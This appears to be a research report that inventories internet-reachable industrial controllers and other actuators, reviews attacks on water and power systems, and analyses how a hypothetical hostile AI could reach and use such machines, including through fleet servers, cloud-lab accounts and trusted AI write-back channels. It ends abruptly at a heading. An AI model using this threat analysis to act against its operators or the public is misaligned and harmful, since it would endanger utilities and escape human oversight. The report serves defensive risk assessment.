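# Machines a Hostile AI Could Control over a Network Today: An Inventory and What It Amounts To

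## What is a network-controllable actuator, and when is one available to an AI?

An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical motion, force, heat or flow. Motors, valves, pumps, circuit breakers, robot arm joints and car brakes are all actuators. A network-controllable actuator is one whose controlling computer accepts commands over a network, so the sender can be in another building or another country. Utilities and manufacturers adopted such equipment because it lets one operator watch many pumping stations from a single desk, and lets a maker correct a fault in thousands of machines without sending a technician to each.

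An AI system has no body, so it can affect the physical world only through people who do what it asks or machines that carry out its commands. Software can easily send any message to any address on the internet, but nearly all such messages would have no lasting effect, because no machine receives them, the machine rejects them, or a worker soon reverses the result. How much an AI could do through machines therefore depends on which ones would carry out its commands, for how long, and what those machines can do.

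### One command, from a remote computer to a pump

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology (OT), as distinct from the information technology (IT) of an office. In its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards institute NIST counts building controls, transport systems and electronic door locks as OT, along with the control systems of factories and power stations.

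At a town waterworks, for example, a pump lifts treated water into a tank. An operator at home opens the operator interface, the screen and software through which staff watch and command a physical process. She raises the set point, the target value for the process, which here is the water level at which the tank counts as full. The interface sends the new number over the network to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. The PLC runs a short program in a loop that reads the level sensor, compares the reading with the set point and works out whether the pump should run. If so, it closes a relay that connects the pump's motor to its electricity supply. According to NIST, the cycle times of such loops range from milliseconds to minutes.

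The signal in this chain only directs the pump. The pump's energy comes from the power grid, so whoever commands it depends on other people to keep the current flowing. The chain also does little to establish who is giving the order. Controllers and operator interfaces exchange messages in special-purpose protocols, most of which "lack any form of authentication", according to the *Research Report* (2024) from Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices. If a stranger's message reaches the PLC, it may look the same as the operator's.

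### What stops a command at the machine

An interlock is a local safeguard, in hardware or separate software, that blocks a dangerous state whatever command arrives. In a waterworks, it might be a float switch in the tank that cuts power to the pump motor when the water lifts the float, even if the PLC is still commanding the pump to run. Plants with worse hazards use a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or breakers, and brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. NIST says these systems are used mainly in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes. Designers used to keep them physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern products let the two communicate or combine them in one device, which presumably makes the safeguard easier to reach from outside.

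The definition includes the word "separate" because plants also put shutdown rules and alarms into the PLC's own program, where an intruder who can rewrite the program can remove them. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other US agencies, describes intruders who altered PLC programs in a way that disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so that equipment could enter unsafe conditions without operators being notified. At one site, the altered program kept doing its normal job while overriding the instructions that held the process within safe limits. Such rules help against accidents and operator error, but they are not interlocks in the sense above.

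For one manufacturer's controllers, the advisory recommends that staff set the physical mode switch to "run". The switch is turned with a key, so a message sent over a network cannot change it. NIST gives similar advice for PLCs and safety systems in general, except when someone is programming them.

Interlocks are little help against a command to shut equipment down. They exist to prevent danger, and for much equipment the safe state is "off". For example, a float switch that can stop a pump does not block a command to stop it. A person usually has to intervene.

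Manual operation means running equipment by hand or with local switches after staff have lost remote control or cut it off. The treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, needed it in July 2026, when its pump stopped during a coordinated attack on industrial equipment across the United States. Crews took the plant offline, the city drew on a backup supply in a local tank, and workers restored the flow in a couple of hours by taking manual control of the pump (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Three more Minnesota communities lost automated controls or communications and kept water and wastewater running through manual procedures, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*.

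Manual operation needs staff who know the plant and who notice that something is wrong. The intruders in the FBI advisory also manipulated the data on operators' screens, and a worker who sees normal readings has no reason to use the hand switch. Manual operation is also tiring to keep up. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an account of attacks on water systems in which hackers locked operators out by changing passwords, forcing utilities into "sustained manual operations".

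Governments have begun to plan for long periods without outside connections. Guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) developed with international partners explains how operators can isolate vital OT from other networks during an incident or when the threat is high. According to iTnews' *ASD to critical infrastructure ops*, the guidance sets a target of running essential services for three months while completely disconnected. A PLC can keep a pump running automatically with the outside cable unplugged, so isolation does not necessarily mean manual operation. Isolation does block all remote commands, including legitimate ones. Some operators may fall well short of the three-month target.

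An actuator is available to an AI if the AI's command can reach it, the controller accepts the command, no interlock blocks the result, and no worker has taken over yet. Availability therefore ends, at the latest, when a worker takes over. In Braham it ended a couple of hours after staff set to work.

### Four ways to reach a machine

"Hostile AI" here means a hypothetical system that pursues ends against its operators' wishes and starts with only network access. It can send messages, open accounts and try to break into computers, but it owns no machines and employs nobody. The attackers in the FBI advisory were human, so the advisory is evidence about what the equipment accepts and what stops it, not about whether an AI could do as well. A hostile AI could reach a machine by four routes.

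The simplest route to a device is direct internet exposure. A device is internet-exposed if it answers connection attempts from the public internet, but answering does not show that it accepts commands. Some do, including nearly half of the operator interfaces that Censys linked to water and wastewater in 2024, which let a visitor change things without logging in. McLaughlin reports that the intruders in the July 2026 attacks seem to have picked easy targets, such as internet-exposed devices that still had their default username and password.

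A controller that is not directly exposed to the internet may still be reachable through the organisation's office network. Companies connect the office to the plant so that managers can see production figures and engineers can diagnose faults from their desks. In one example layout in NIST's guide, the corporate network has access to every control centre, and staff can reach field sites remotely for troubleshooting. An intruder who takes over an office computer can try to use the same connections. NIST recommends firewalls between the two networks, separate logins for the plant, and unidirectional gateways, which let readings leave the plant but let no commands in. These defences make attacking through the office more work than attacking a directly exposed controller.

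Many newer machines are controlled through a fleet server, a central computer that the maker or operator uses to send instructions or updates to many machines at once. Software updates that a machine receives over its network connection are called over-the-air updates. Industrial equipment has a similar layer that NIST calls the platform tier, which is software in a data centre or in the cloud that receives control commands and forwards them to devices in the field. These servers are attractive to an attacker because a single intrusion might allow control of every machine the server manages.

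In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that an attacker could be "one software update or hack away" from using a robot for a wide variety of actions. They include a rogue AI agent among the conceivable attackers. They discuss risks in a possible future with far more capable robots and AI and do not document incidents, so the paper gives good reason to examine this route but little idea of how hard it would be to use. Among other policies, they suggest letting robots accept software updates only while at rest and physically wired to an authorised charging station, which would limit updates to places where someone can control the equipment.

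The remaining route is for the AI to become an ordinary paying customer, which requires no intrusion. In a cloud laboratory, for example, instruments carry out experiments that remote customers specify in software. An AI with an account and a means of payment would have the same access as any other customer. It would also face the same limits, because the operator decides what services to offer, may check the orders and can close the account. But as long as the staff think the orders are legitimate, they have no reason to use the hand switch, and they will load materials and repair the instruments. This access could last much longer than access gained by a break-in, but it depends on human labour from the start.

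### Five questions for each class of machine

How useful a class of machines, such as pumps or drones, would be to a hostile AI depends on the answers to five questions. Without those answers, a count of connected devices is of little use.

1. How many are there? One pump that a stranger can stop is a local problem. The same weakness in a very large number of similar machines could be a national one. Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about a vulnerability common to many robots, for this reason.

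2. By which route can a command reach them? Machines that an intruder has to find and enter one at a time are much less useful than machines that share a fleet server.

3. What can they do on command? Hardware sets a ceiling that clever software cannot raise. A robot without a gripper cannot pick anything up, and Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hijacked robot vacuum cleaner could do far less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They propose that designers leave out any capability that a robot's task does not need.

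4. What stops them locally? This covers interlocks and physical switches, and also whether anyone is near enough to use a switch.

5. Who fuels and repairs them? NIST notes that OT equipment typically stays in service for 10 to 15 years, that some of it sits at isolated sites which take real effort to reach, and that support sometimes comes from a single vendor. Even a software fix can require people on site. An industry adviser told McLaughlin that the manufacturer has to certify the fix and that the owner may have to take the plant offline to install it.

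### Stopping a pump and building a pump

It helps to distinguish three grades of physical ability, and the water pump shows the difference between them fairly well.

Disruption capacity is the ability to stop, damage or misdirect a physical process that others run. Whoever stopped the pump in Braham had it. An attack might also do more than stop a process. A water operator in Vermont told NPR that he had come to worry about a hacker bursting a pipe by making the pressure fluctuate, though McLaughlin does not report that this has happened.

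Directed physical work is the ability to make, move or repair chosen things, repeatedly and to a plan. The pump is nearly useless for this because it only moves water, and only through the pipes that people have connected to it. No sequence of commands will make it lift a box, mend a valve or build another pump. A factory robot or laboratory instrument is more useful because it can carry out different tasks within its reach, provided that someone has put the right materials there.

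Self-maintenance is the ability of a set of machines, as a whole, to fuel, repair and replace its members without human labour. Replacing a worn-out pump, for example, would take one machine to cast the housing, another to wind the motor, and others to carry the finished pump to the site and bolt it down. All of those machines also wear out, as do the power stations that supply them.

Controlling more machines of the same kind does not raise the grade. Ten thousand pumps could cause much more disruption than one, but they still could not build another pump. Disruption also depends on people, because a process can be disrupted only while somebody keeps it running. An AI that disrupted a region so badly that workers stopped turning up would soon lose its targets and its own electricity.

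If existing machines can do directed work and maintain themselves, a hostile AI could keep acting without human help, and people could not stop it by refusing to cooperate. If the machines can only cause disruption, the AI would have to hire, persuade, deceive or threaten people to get anything built, moved or repaired, and their refusal would remain a real safeguard. People disagree about which of these describes the machines now in service.

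The answer may also change. Vermeer and colleagues say the worst cases involve robots that can move around, handle objects dexterously and run a highly general AI model on board. They add that if robots had taken over much of the work of repairing infrastructure before a large attack, people trained to do it might be scarce afterward.

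## How many industrial controllers can be reached from the internet?

Outsiders can count the controllers a hostile AI might reach only if they are exposed directly to the internet. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counted about 134,000 exposed hosts running industrial control services in early 2026, up roughly 4% from about 129,000 in 2024. A host here means whatever answers at one internet address. The United States had over 40,000, more than four times as many as second-place Turkey. About 70% of the hosts worldwide were on consumer and mobile networks.

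The figure of 134,000 is probably within about a factor of two of the true number of addresses that respond in a recognisable industrial protocol. It is a poor guide to how many machines an intruder could control, because many of these hosts would not accept an intruder's commands or do not control anything important, and many controllers that no scan can find are reachable by other routes.

### How a scan identifies a controller

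Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how their company scans the internet in two stages. In the first, its servers send about 26.5 million short messages a second to ports, the numbered entry points at each internet address where different programs listen. An answer shows only that something is there, so in the second stage the scanner works out which protocol the program uses and completes that protocol's opening exchange, or handshake. Censys has written about 200 protocol scanners, including some for industrial equipment. Many controllers send their maker, model and software version during the handshake without requiring a password.

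Internet scans miss some devices. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that at any given time Censys has found 98% of the services on the ten most popular ports, but only 62% of those on all 65,000 or so. A full pass over every port takes nine months. Some networks block scanners, and some records list devices that have since gone offline. Industrial devices are so rare that they barely affect these percentages, so the share of exposed controllers that Censys finds could be higher or lower.

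One host can run several services, so a count of services is larger than a count of hosts. Censys found 6,502 exposed services on 6,057 hosts for automatic tank gauges, which monitor fuel at petrol stations. The two counts are close in that case, but confusing them can mislead readers. In November 2024, Censys announced a worldwide total in *Identifies over 145,000 exposed Industrial Control Systems (ICS) services worldwide*, and the headline of SecurityWeek's *ICS Security* called the services "systems". Someone who compared that headline with the 134,000 hosts of 2026 would conclude that exposure had fallen, although Censys's count of hosts rose.

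How much a hostile AI could do with these controllers depends on how many would accept changes from a stranger, which a handshake does not test. Testing it would mean trying to alter other people's equipment, which could cause an accident and is a crime in many countries. Nobody appears to have published a worldwide count of writable controllers. A PLC with its mode switch set to "run" may report its model and software version to a scanner but reject a new program, and a count of hosts does not distinguish it from a PLC that would accept one.

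### Why the counts disagree

In April 2024, Kopriva compared Censys's count of industrial devices accessible from the internet with counts from Shodan, a commercial search engine for connected devices, and Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans for security problems (*It appears that the number of industrial devices accessible from the internet*). Censys's total was nearly four times Shadowserver's, largely because Censys had labelled some devices as industrial that used none of the common industrial protocols. When Kopriva limited the search to those protocols, Censys's total fell by more than half and roughly matched Shodan's.

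Shadowserver's count was still much lower, mainly because it found only about 6,300 devices using Modbus, a protocol that many industrial sensors and actuators use. Censys found 54,770 Modbus devices and Shodan about 33,000. Kopriva thought the true total for all protocols was probably between 61,000 and 111,000.

Two other counts are higher. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports monthly totals from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. By far the highest total comes from a study by Palo Alto Networks, Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, summarised in Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* (2026). That total includes remote access portals and building automation servers, and most of the services the study found were on ordinary web ports.

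| Source of the count | Period | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowserver, reported by Kopriva | April 2024 | Industrial devices | 61,700 |
| Censys, narrowed by Kopriva | April 2024 | Devices using common industrial protocols | 106,200 |
| Shodan, reported by Kopriva | April 2024 | Industrial devices | 111,100 |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Hosts running industrial services | about 134,000 |
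| Umbelino | 2025, per month | Addresses using any of 15 protocols | about 180,000 |
| Censys, reported by Kopriva | April 2024 | Everything Censys labelled industrial | 237,200 |
| Palo Alto Networks and partners, reported by Help Net Security | 2024 | Addresses hosting any OT device or service | 1.77 million |

Some of the "controllers" are honeypots, which imitate real equipment so that security researchers can watch intruders attack them. Censys had labelled 307 of Kopriva's 106,200 devices as honeypots, but he expected the real number to be significantly higher. More realistic honeypots are harder to exclude from the count, and *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) warns that scanners probably mistake some honeypots for real devices and some real devices for honeypots.

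The trend is also less certain than the totals suggest. In July 2026 Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported Censys's preliminary count for early 2026 as 138,000 hosts. After further inspection, Censys (2026) decided in August that some were probably not real industrial devices and removed them, which cut the apparent growth since 2024 from 9,000 hosts to 5,000. The count for a single product can change by more than this. According to Censys's *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026), the number of exposed copies of Niagara, a software framework for running building systems, rose from about 43,000 in June 2025 to over 62,000 in September, then fell to about 40,000 by March 2026, and the company does not know why. Umbelino also found roughly flat totals through most of 2025, so "no clear change" probably describes the past two years better than "4% growth".

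Censys, Bitsight and Palo Alto Networks all sell security products, and high counts help sell them, which is a reason to check what each count includes. But this incentive does not explain most of the disagreement. Censys reduced its own total, and the non-profit's figure is low largely because it found so few Modbus devices.

### One maker's controllers, counted five ways

The problems are easier to see in a smaller population. In April 2026, US agencies warned that intruders were targeting PLCs made by Rockwell Automation. Censys' *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026) reports 5,219 exposed Rockwell hosts worldwide on the day of the warning, 3,891 of them in the United States. By 30 July, Censys' counts had fallen to 4,148 worldwide and 2,945 in the United States.

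In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Cheek (2026) investigated why such counts differ. Using Shodan's data, he found only 1,610 Rockwell hosts in the United States, and 1,512 after removing likely decoys. In one group of decoys, 42 "controllers" on rented cloud servers all gave the same made-up serial number.

Cheek then estimated how many sites the hosts represented. Devices at one site often have neighbouring internet addresses because the owner activated them together. He grouped neighbouring addresses in a sample of 434 US hosts and got 285 apparent installations, or about two for every three hosts. The sample was not random, and the method can merge unrelated customers or split one site in two. About a third of the hosts in Censys's worldwide data were cellular modems with a PLC connected behind them. The modem makes little difference to whether a stranger's message can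 get through, but it means a host is better thought of as a path to equipment than as a controller.

The total also depends on how long the count runs. Cheek found 1,512 devices at a single point in time, but 2,810 over a month. Umbelino warns that devices change their internet addresses often, so a long count can include the same device several times. Cheek checked for this by matching serial numbers and models, and only 28 of 2,623 devices had appeared at more than one address. He concluded that most of the extra hosts were devices whose connections drop out and come back. Both could be right, since Umbelino studied many makers and countries and Cheek studied one maker in one country. For US Rockwell equipment, a count at one point in time seems to miss about half of the devices that are reachable at some point in the month.

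Cheek estimates that between 1,600 and 2,100 separate US installations are reachable at any given moment. He works for Flare, which sells a service for finding exposed equipment and could benefit from his advice that operators check their own networks instead of relying on published counts. Still, he describes his method in enough detail for others to dispute it. He also declines to say why Censys's US figure fell by almost a quarter between April and July. Owners may have disconnected equipment after the warning, but intermittent links or a change in scanner coverage could also explain the drop.

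### From 40,000 devices to the ones that matter

Censys's 2024 study found more than 40,000 exposed devices in the United States. Over half used protocols for controlling building systems such as heating, ventilation and lighting. Excluding these left 18,000 devices that were more likely to run industrial processes. If each device is one host and Cheek's ratio applies to all of them, which nobody has checked, they would be at about 12,000 sites.

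The figure of 18,000 doesn't show what the devices control. Censys notes that automation protocols rarely reveal who owns a device or which industry it serves. The same model of PLC might control a town's main pump or an ornamental fountain. Some exposed devices, such as tank gauges, mostly take measurements, and some PLCs have interlocks behind them that would block the most dangerous commands. We therefore don't know how many US controllers a stranger could use to cause serious disruption. The number is presumably well below 18,000, but a few hundred pumps and valves in critical places could still do a lot of damage.

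Building controls belong in the inventory because switching off the cooling in a hospital or a data centre could do more harm than stopping many small industrial machines. But when people hear "134,000 industrial control systems", they usually think of factories, waterworks and power stations rather than building controls.

Two things reduce the work of breaking into many exposed devices. Contractors often install equipment with the same settings for many customers, so, as Umbelino points out, a method that works at one site may work at all the others. Over 80% of exposed industrial hosts also run an ordinary IT service, such as a web page, according to Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026), which covers Censys's full 2026 report. An attacker might get in through that service without understanding the industrial protocol.

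### Owners who are hard to warn

Researchers who find an exposed controller on a mobile network often cannot warn its owner. Pump houses, substations and remote wells may be connected only through a cellular modem, and the public record for the modem's address lists the phone company, not the utility. The phone company has no authority over the equipment and may not pass on the warning. Help Net Security reports that Verizon's cellular network alone has 10% of the world's exposed industrial hosts and 27.5% of the exposed operator interfaces.

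Some owners do not know that their controllers can be reached from the internet. Censys cites a warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that staff, vendors or contractors may have installed cellular modems without documenting them, and that routine checks may leave them out. Umbelino suggests that internet providers look for industrial protocols on their networks and contact the customers directly.

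Warnings can work when someone can identify the owner. Censys (2026) says it found more than 400 exposed operator interfaces and, with the US Environmental Protection Agency, secured over 96% of the exposed systems at US water facilities. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because operator interfaces often display a place name or other clues to the owner that a bare PLC does not. Fixing these interfaces first makes sense because they are the easiest equipment for a stranger to understand and use.

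The lack of ownership records also hinders an AI that wants to attack a specific target, though not one that only wants to cause trouble somewhere. An AI that wanted to stop a particular city's water supply could not simply look up the city's controllers. The location data is unreliable too. Cheek found that a device on a mobile network usually appears to be where the phone company's equipment is.

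### Controllers that no scan can find

There seems to be no good estimate of how many PLCs are in service, and therefore none of what share is exposed. Umbelino says that the total number of industrial devices is rarely known even for a single country. To compare countries, he divides the number of exposed devices in each by the energy its industries use. He admits that this is a coarse substitute, and it doesn't show what share of devices is exposed.

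Most controllers probably sit behind an office network or a vendor's maintenance link, where an internet-wide scan does not find them. Palo Alto Networks and its partners report in their study that over 70% of attacks on OT begin in IT networks. Palo Alto Networks sells firewalls, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits with how plants are connected.

A 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, gives more weight to direct exposure. According to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026), 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as an initial route of attack, up from 33% a year earlier. Another 30% named compromised suppliers, and 24% named removable media such as USB drives and engineers' laptops, which can carry malicious software into a plant with no outside connection.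 These results do not necessarily conflict with the 70% figure, because they record what respondents reported rather than where attacks started. Both suggest that a determined intruder would still have other ways in if every directly exposed port were closed.

The survey also covers AI systems that can write data or commands back to the control system, a route that hardly existed a few years ago. Among organisations that use AI in their industrial operations, 26% said theirs could do this, usually through a cloud connection, and another 26% did not know. A hostile AI that took over one of these services would send its commands through an already trusted channel. Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey, recommends that plants check each value from the AI against the equipment's limits, restrict how fast values can change, and require a person to approve any change that affects safety.

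## What physical effects have intruders achieved through industrial controllers?

Past attacks are a better guide than any count of devices to what an intruder can do with an industrial controller. Most intruders have taken control away from staff for hours or days, and some have stopped the service the equipment provides. They have rarely broken anything that took long to replace. In October 2026, however, attackers ruined food and started fires in French shops without needing to understand a complicated plant, so lasting damage now looks easier to cause than it did a year ago.

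This report uses three terms for these results. Loss of control means that staff can no longer monitor or operate their equipment remotely, or that an intruder is operating it. Temporary loss of service means that customers go without water, heat or electricity until someone restores it. Lasting damage means that someone has to repair or replace a machine, a building or a stock of goods. These effects can occur separately. For example, a pump may keep running after staff lose control of it, and a city can lose electricity while every machine in the grid is intact.

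### The July 2026 attacks on US water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, a coordinated attack hit the operational technology of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota, according to a statement from the state's IT agency reported by SC Media. Three days later, the FBI and EPA announced in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.

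The intruders reached PLCs that were directly exposed to the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, which locked out the utilities' own staff. At some sites the staff only lost the ability to monitor the equipment, and at others the equipment also stopped working. Utilities reported effects to the FBI that included flooding and loss of pressure. Low pressure can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes, so a utility may tell its customers to boil their water.

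The worst case seems to have been in Georgia. The think tank CSIS graded the severity of each attack it could find, and only one rose above "medium-low", according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026). The intruders in that attack locked out the operators and shut down a pump station, and the water pressure dropped. This is presumably the failure that McLaughlin describes in Clayton County, outside Atlanta, where officials issued a brief boil-water advisory. SC Media also reports boil-water notices in Minnesota, but this may be a mistake, because officials in the four Minnesota communities that WaterWorld names said the water remained safe to drink.

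The effects were milder elsewhere, as in Braham. Maple Plain, also in Minnesota, declared a state of emergency but soon decided the immediate threat had passed. Nine systems in Michigan reported attacks, but all maintained safe service.

The FBI and EPA found that the harm to each town depended on whether its PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, on the PLC's model and function, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. The same intrusion could therefore stop the water in one town but only cut off remote readings in another.

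At least one organisation also found that its PLCs' programs had changed, after staff noticed differences between several sites. This is more worrying than a changed password, which staff notice as soon as they try to log in, because an altered program can keep running undetected until someone compares it with a good copy.

### How large was the campaign?

Published figures for the campaign's size vary widely. The CSIS count lists 55 attacks in nine states, 36 of them in Minnesota. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a separate CSIS commentary by Nikita Shah, puts the campaign at no fewer than 12 states and 100 municipalities. CISA says it saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed water systems in July, according to Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*.

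CISA's figure covers systems that intruders targeted, which may include some where nothing happened. Nobody appears to have published a count of the places where water stopped, overflowed or lost pressure. The number of such places is probably much smaller than 100, judging by the CSIS grades. Even so, Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told McLaughlin that he could not recall an attack with operational effects on so many targets at once. He also knew of victims outside the water sector.

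### Who was responsible?

US officials suspected Iran from the start. Turan (2026) reported on 31 July that investigators had not reached a firm conclusion and were also considering whether the attackers had disguised their identity. By 10 August, US intelligence agencies blamed Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps for the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026). The government had still not officially named anyone when McLaughlin wrote on 12 August.

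Shah reports that CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to the Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. McLaughlin had found no such claim by 12 August, so the group presumably made it later. The claim is weak evidence because, as Shah points out, Iranian groups publicise their attacks for effect and sometimes exaggerate them.

Evidence pointing to Iran grew in the autumn. In November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress in written testimony that Iranian government hackers had targeted American networks since the war began in February, with a growing focus on water and four other sectors (Hindustan Times, *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*). At the end of the month, researchers at Palo Alto Networks reported that CyberAv3ngers had worked for 18 months on tools for tampering with controllers, with US water utilities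 among the targets, according to ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026). As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have formally attributed the July campaign, but Iran remains by far the most likely culprit.

### Cases since Stuxnet

The July campaign hit unusually many places, but its effects at each one were typical. The table lists it alongside the best-known cases of the past 17 years or so.

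| Case | What moved | How long it lasted | How staff reversed it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Centrifuges spun at harmful speeds | Months | Replaced about 1,000 machines | Lasting damage |
| German steel mill, reported 2014 | A blast furnace that staff could not shut down properly | No figure published | No account published | Lasting damage |
| Ukrainian power grid, December 2015 | Circuit breakers opened | Up to six hours | Closed the breakers by hand | Temporary loss of service |
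| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | The safety system shut the plant down | No official figure | Investigated and restarted the plant | Temporary loss of service |
| Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, November 2023 | A pump reportedly stopped | No figure published | Ran the station by hand | Loss of control |
| Muleshoe, Texas, January 2024 | A water tank overflowed | 30–45 minutes | Took over by hand | Loss of control |
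| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | Heating stopped in over 600 apartment buildings | Almost two days | Restored the heating controllers | Temporary loss of service |
| Norwegian dam, April 2025 | A valve opened fully | About four hours | Closed the valve | Loss of control |
| Polish energy plants, December 2025 | No known change in output | Until staff restored the links | Repaired or replaced communication devices | Loss of control, damaged control equipment |
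| US water systems, July 2026 | Pumps stopped at some sites | A couple of hours in Braham | Ran equipment by hand | Loss of control, some temporary loss of service |
| UK power plant, August 2026 | The plant went offline | Several days | No account published | Temporary loss of service |
| French food shops, October 2026 | Freezers heated up | Overnight | Discarded food, dealt with fires | Lasting damage |

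The evidence for these rows is uneven. Investigators have described the Ukrainian power cut and Stuxnet in great detail. The steel mill case rests on a short passage in the 2014 annual report of Germany's federal information security office, which did not name the mill or estimate the cost of the damage. The UK case rests on one sentence in TechRadar's *France accuses Iran of supermarket freezer hacking*. That article also dates the Minnesota attacks to August instead of July, so its date for the British plant may be wrong too.

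Some of the smaller cases were close to pranks. At Aliquippa, intruders put a political message on the controller's screen and, according to Sophos' *Iranian Cyber Av3ngers Compromise Unitronics Systems*, shut down a pump on a drinking water line. Hammer's blog post *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, which draws on US government documents, counts at least 75 compromised Unitronics controllers in the United States, at least 34 of them at water and wastewater systems. At the Norwegian dam, intruders had control for four hours and opened a valve that released about 500 extra litres of water a second. The river below could easily carry this, and nobody was hurt.

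### How many attacks a year have physical consequences?

Waterfall Security, a company that makes gateways for industrial networks, publishes a yearly count of deliberate, publicly recorded cyberattacks that had physical consequences in industries such as manufacturing, transport or utilities. For 2024 it counted 76, which affected about 1,000 sites.

Most of the 76 attacks involved ransomware, which encrypts a victim's computers until the victim pays. Many companies halted production because they could not take orders or track stock without those computers, and others stopped as a precaution. Hammer describes a US gas operator whose staff lost their screens to ransomware in 2020. The operator never lost control of the process, but it shut the facility down for about two days anyway. The shutdown counts as a physical consequence even though the attackers never touched the controllers.

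Counts of attacks on industrial organisations are much higher when they include attacks that changed no physical process. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q1 2026* (2026) lists 131 incidents that victims publicly confirmed in the first quarter of 2026 alone. The counts differ too much in years and rules for a proper comparison, but it seems likely that only a minority of such attacks affect physical operations, and that intruders send commands to machines in only a small share of those.

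All of these counts omit unreported attacks, and they can also omit failed ones. In November 2026, staff at an Illinois dam blocked an attempted intrusion and kept the dam running safely, according to Hindustan Times' *Illinois investigates apparent cyberattack on Algonquin Dam on Fox River*. A count of physical consequences would not include such an attempt, so the published cases make intruders look more successful than they are.

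### Restoring the service and restoring control

Staff usually restore the service long before they regain full remote control. In December 2015, intruders took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened breakers at about 30 substations, which cut off roughly 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. The intruders had also overwritten the software in devices that carried commands to the substations, and the distributors worked without some of their remote controls for months.

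According to *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*, intruders attacked renewable energy plants, a combined heat and power plant and a manufacturer in Poland in December 2025. They deployed wiper malware, which destroys data, and damaged remote terminal units, small devices that pass readings and commands between a site and a distant control room. The grid companies could no longer monitor or control the wind and solar plants, but those plants kept generating electricity, and the combined heat and power plant kept supplying heat to its customers.

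The water utilities hit in July faced a long clean-up too. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that it can take days or weeks to find every exposed device, rebuild remote access, check the backups and review every controller. The last backup may contain the intruder's changes, so the FBI and EPA advise checking it before reloading it.

Shah credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding or contamination. She is probably right about contamination, but the FBI and EPA had already listed flooding among the effects. Hand switches can limit how long an effect lasts, but they can't undo what happens before someone notices. In Muleshoe, water overflowed for at least half an hour before anyone noticed.

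Manual operation also depends on having enough people. The United States has over 150,000 water and wastewater systems, and many are tiny. Cavendish, Vermont, has two operators for its water and wastewater, one of whom McLaughlin interviewed. Two people can run a plant by hand for a day, but probably not around the clock for a month. Small towns might normally ask a neighbour or a contractor for help, but in an attack on many towns at once, the neighbours would be busy running their own systems, and a contractor who had installed the same vulnerable setup for many customers would have to help all of them at the same time. The July campaign did not last long enough to test this.

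### Why lasting damage has been rare

Breaking a machine usually takes more knowledge than stopping it. An intruder can stop a pump without knowing what the pump is for. Stuxnet's makers had to know which equipment controlled the centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and what speeds would harm them. Their software searched for that arrangement of equipment and did nothing to other machinery. NDTV's *Iran Dials Up Cyber Attack Pressure, Targets Supermarkets, Water Systems* names the United States and Israel as the developers, as most accounts do, though neither government has formally acknowledged it. Few attackers have the money and intelligence services for such a project, and its results were useless against any other plant.

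Interlocks are a further obstacle, and an attack on one can itself trigger a safe shutdown. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety instrumented system. While they were installing their own software on the system's controllers, some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, as designed. The shutdown interrupted production and exposed the intruders. The case is alarming because disabling a safety system makes sense mainly as preparation for an accident that could kill people.

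Attackers also need time. Stuxnet worked over months and fed operators normal readings while the centrifuges failed. Without such false readings, an attacker has to do the damage before staff can respond. The July intruders made their presence obvious by locking people out of their own equipment, and workers were using the hand switches within hours.

Some attackers have tried to cause lasting damage and failed. In December 2016, a year after the first power cut, attackers used malicious software to cut the electricity in part of Kyiv for about an hour. Researchers at Dragos later argued that they had also meant to disable relays that protect equipment from electrical faults, so that the crews restoring the power might damage the grid. Errors in the software seem to have prevented this. Shah lists another attempt, in April 2020, when attackers tried to raise the chlorine in Israeli drinking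 water to poisonous levels.

### The French freezers

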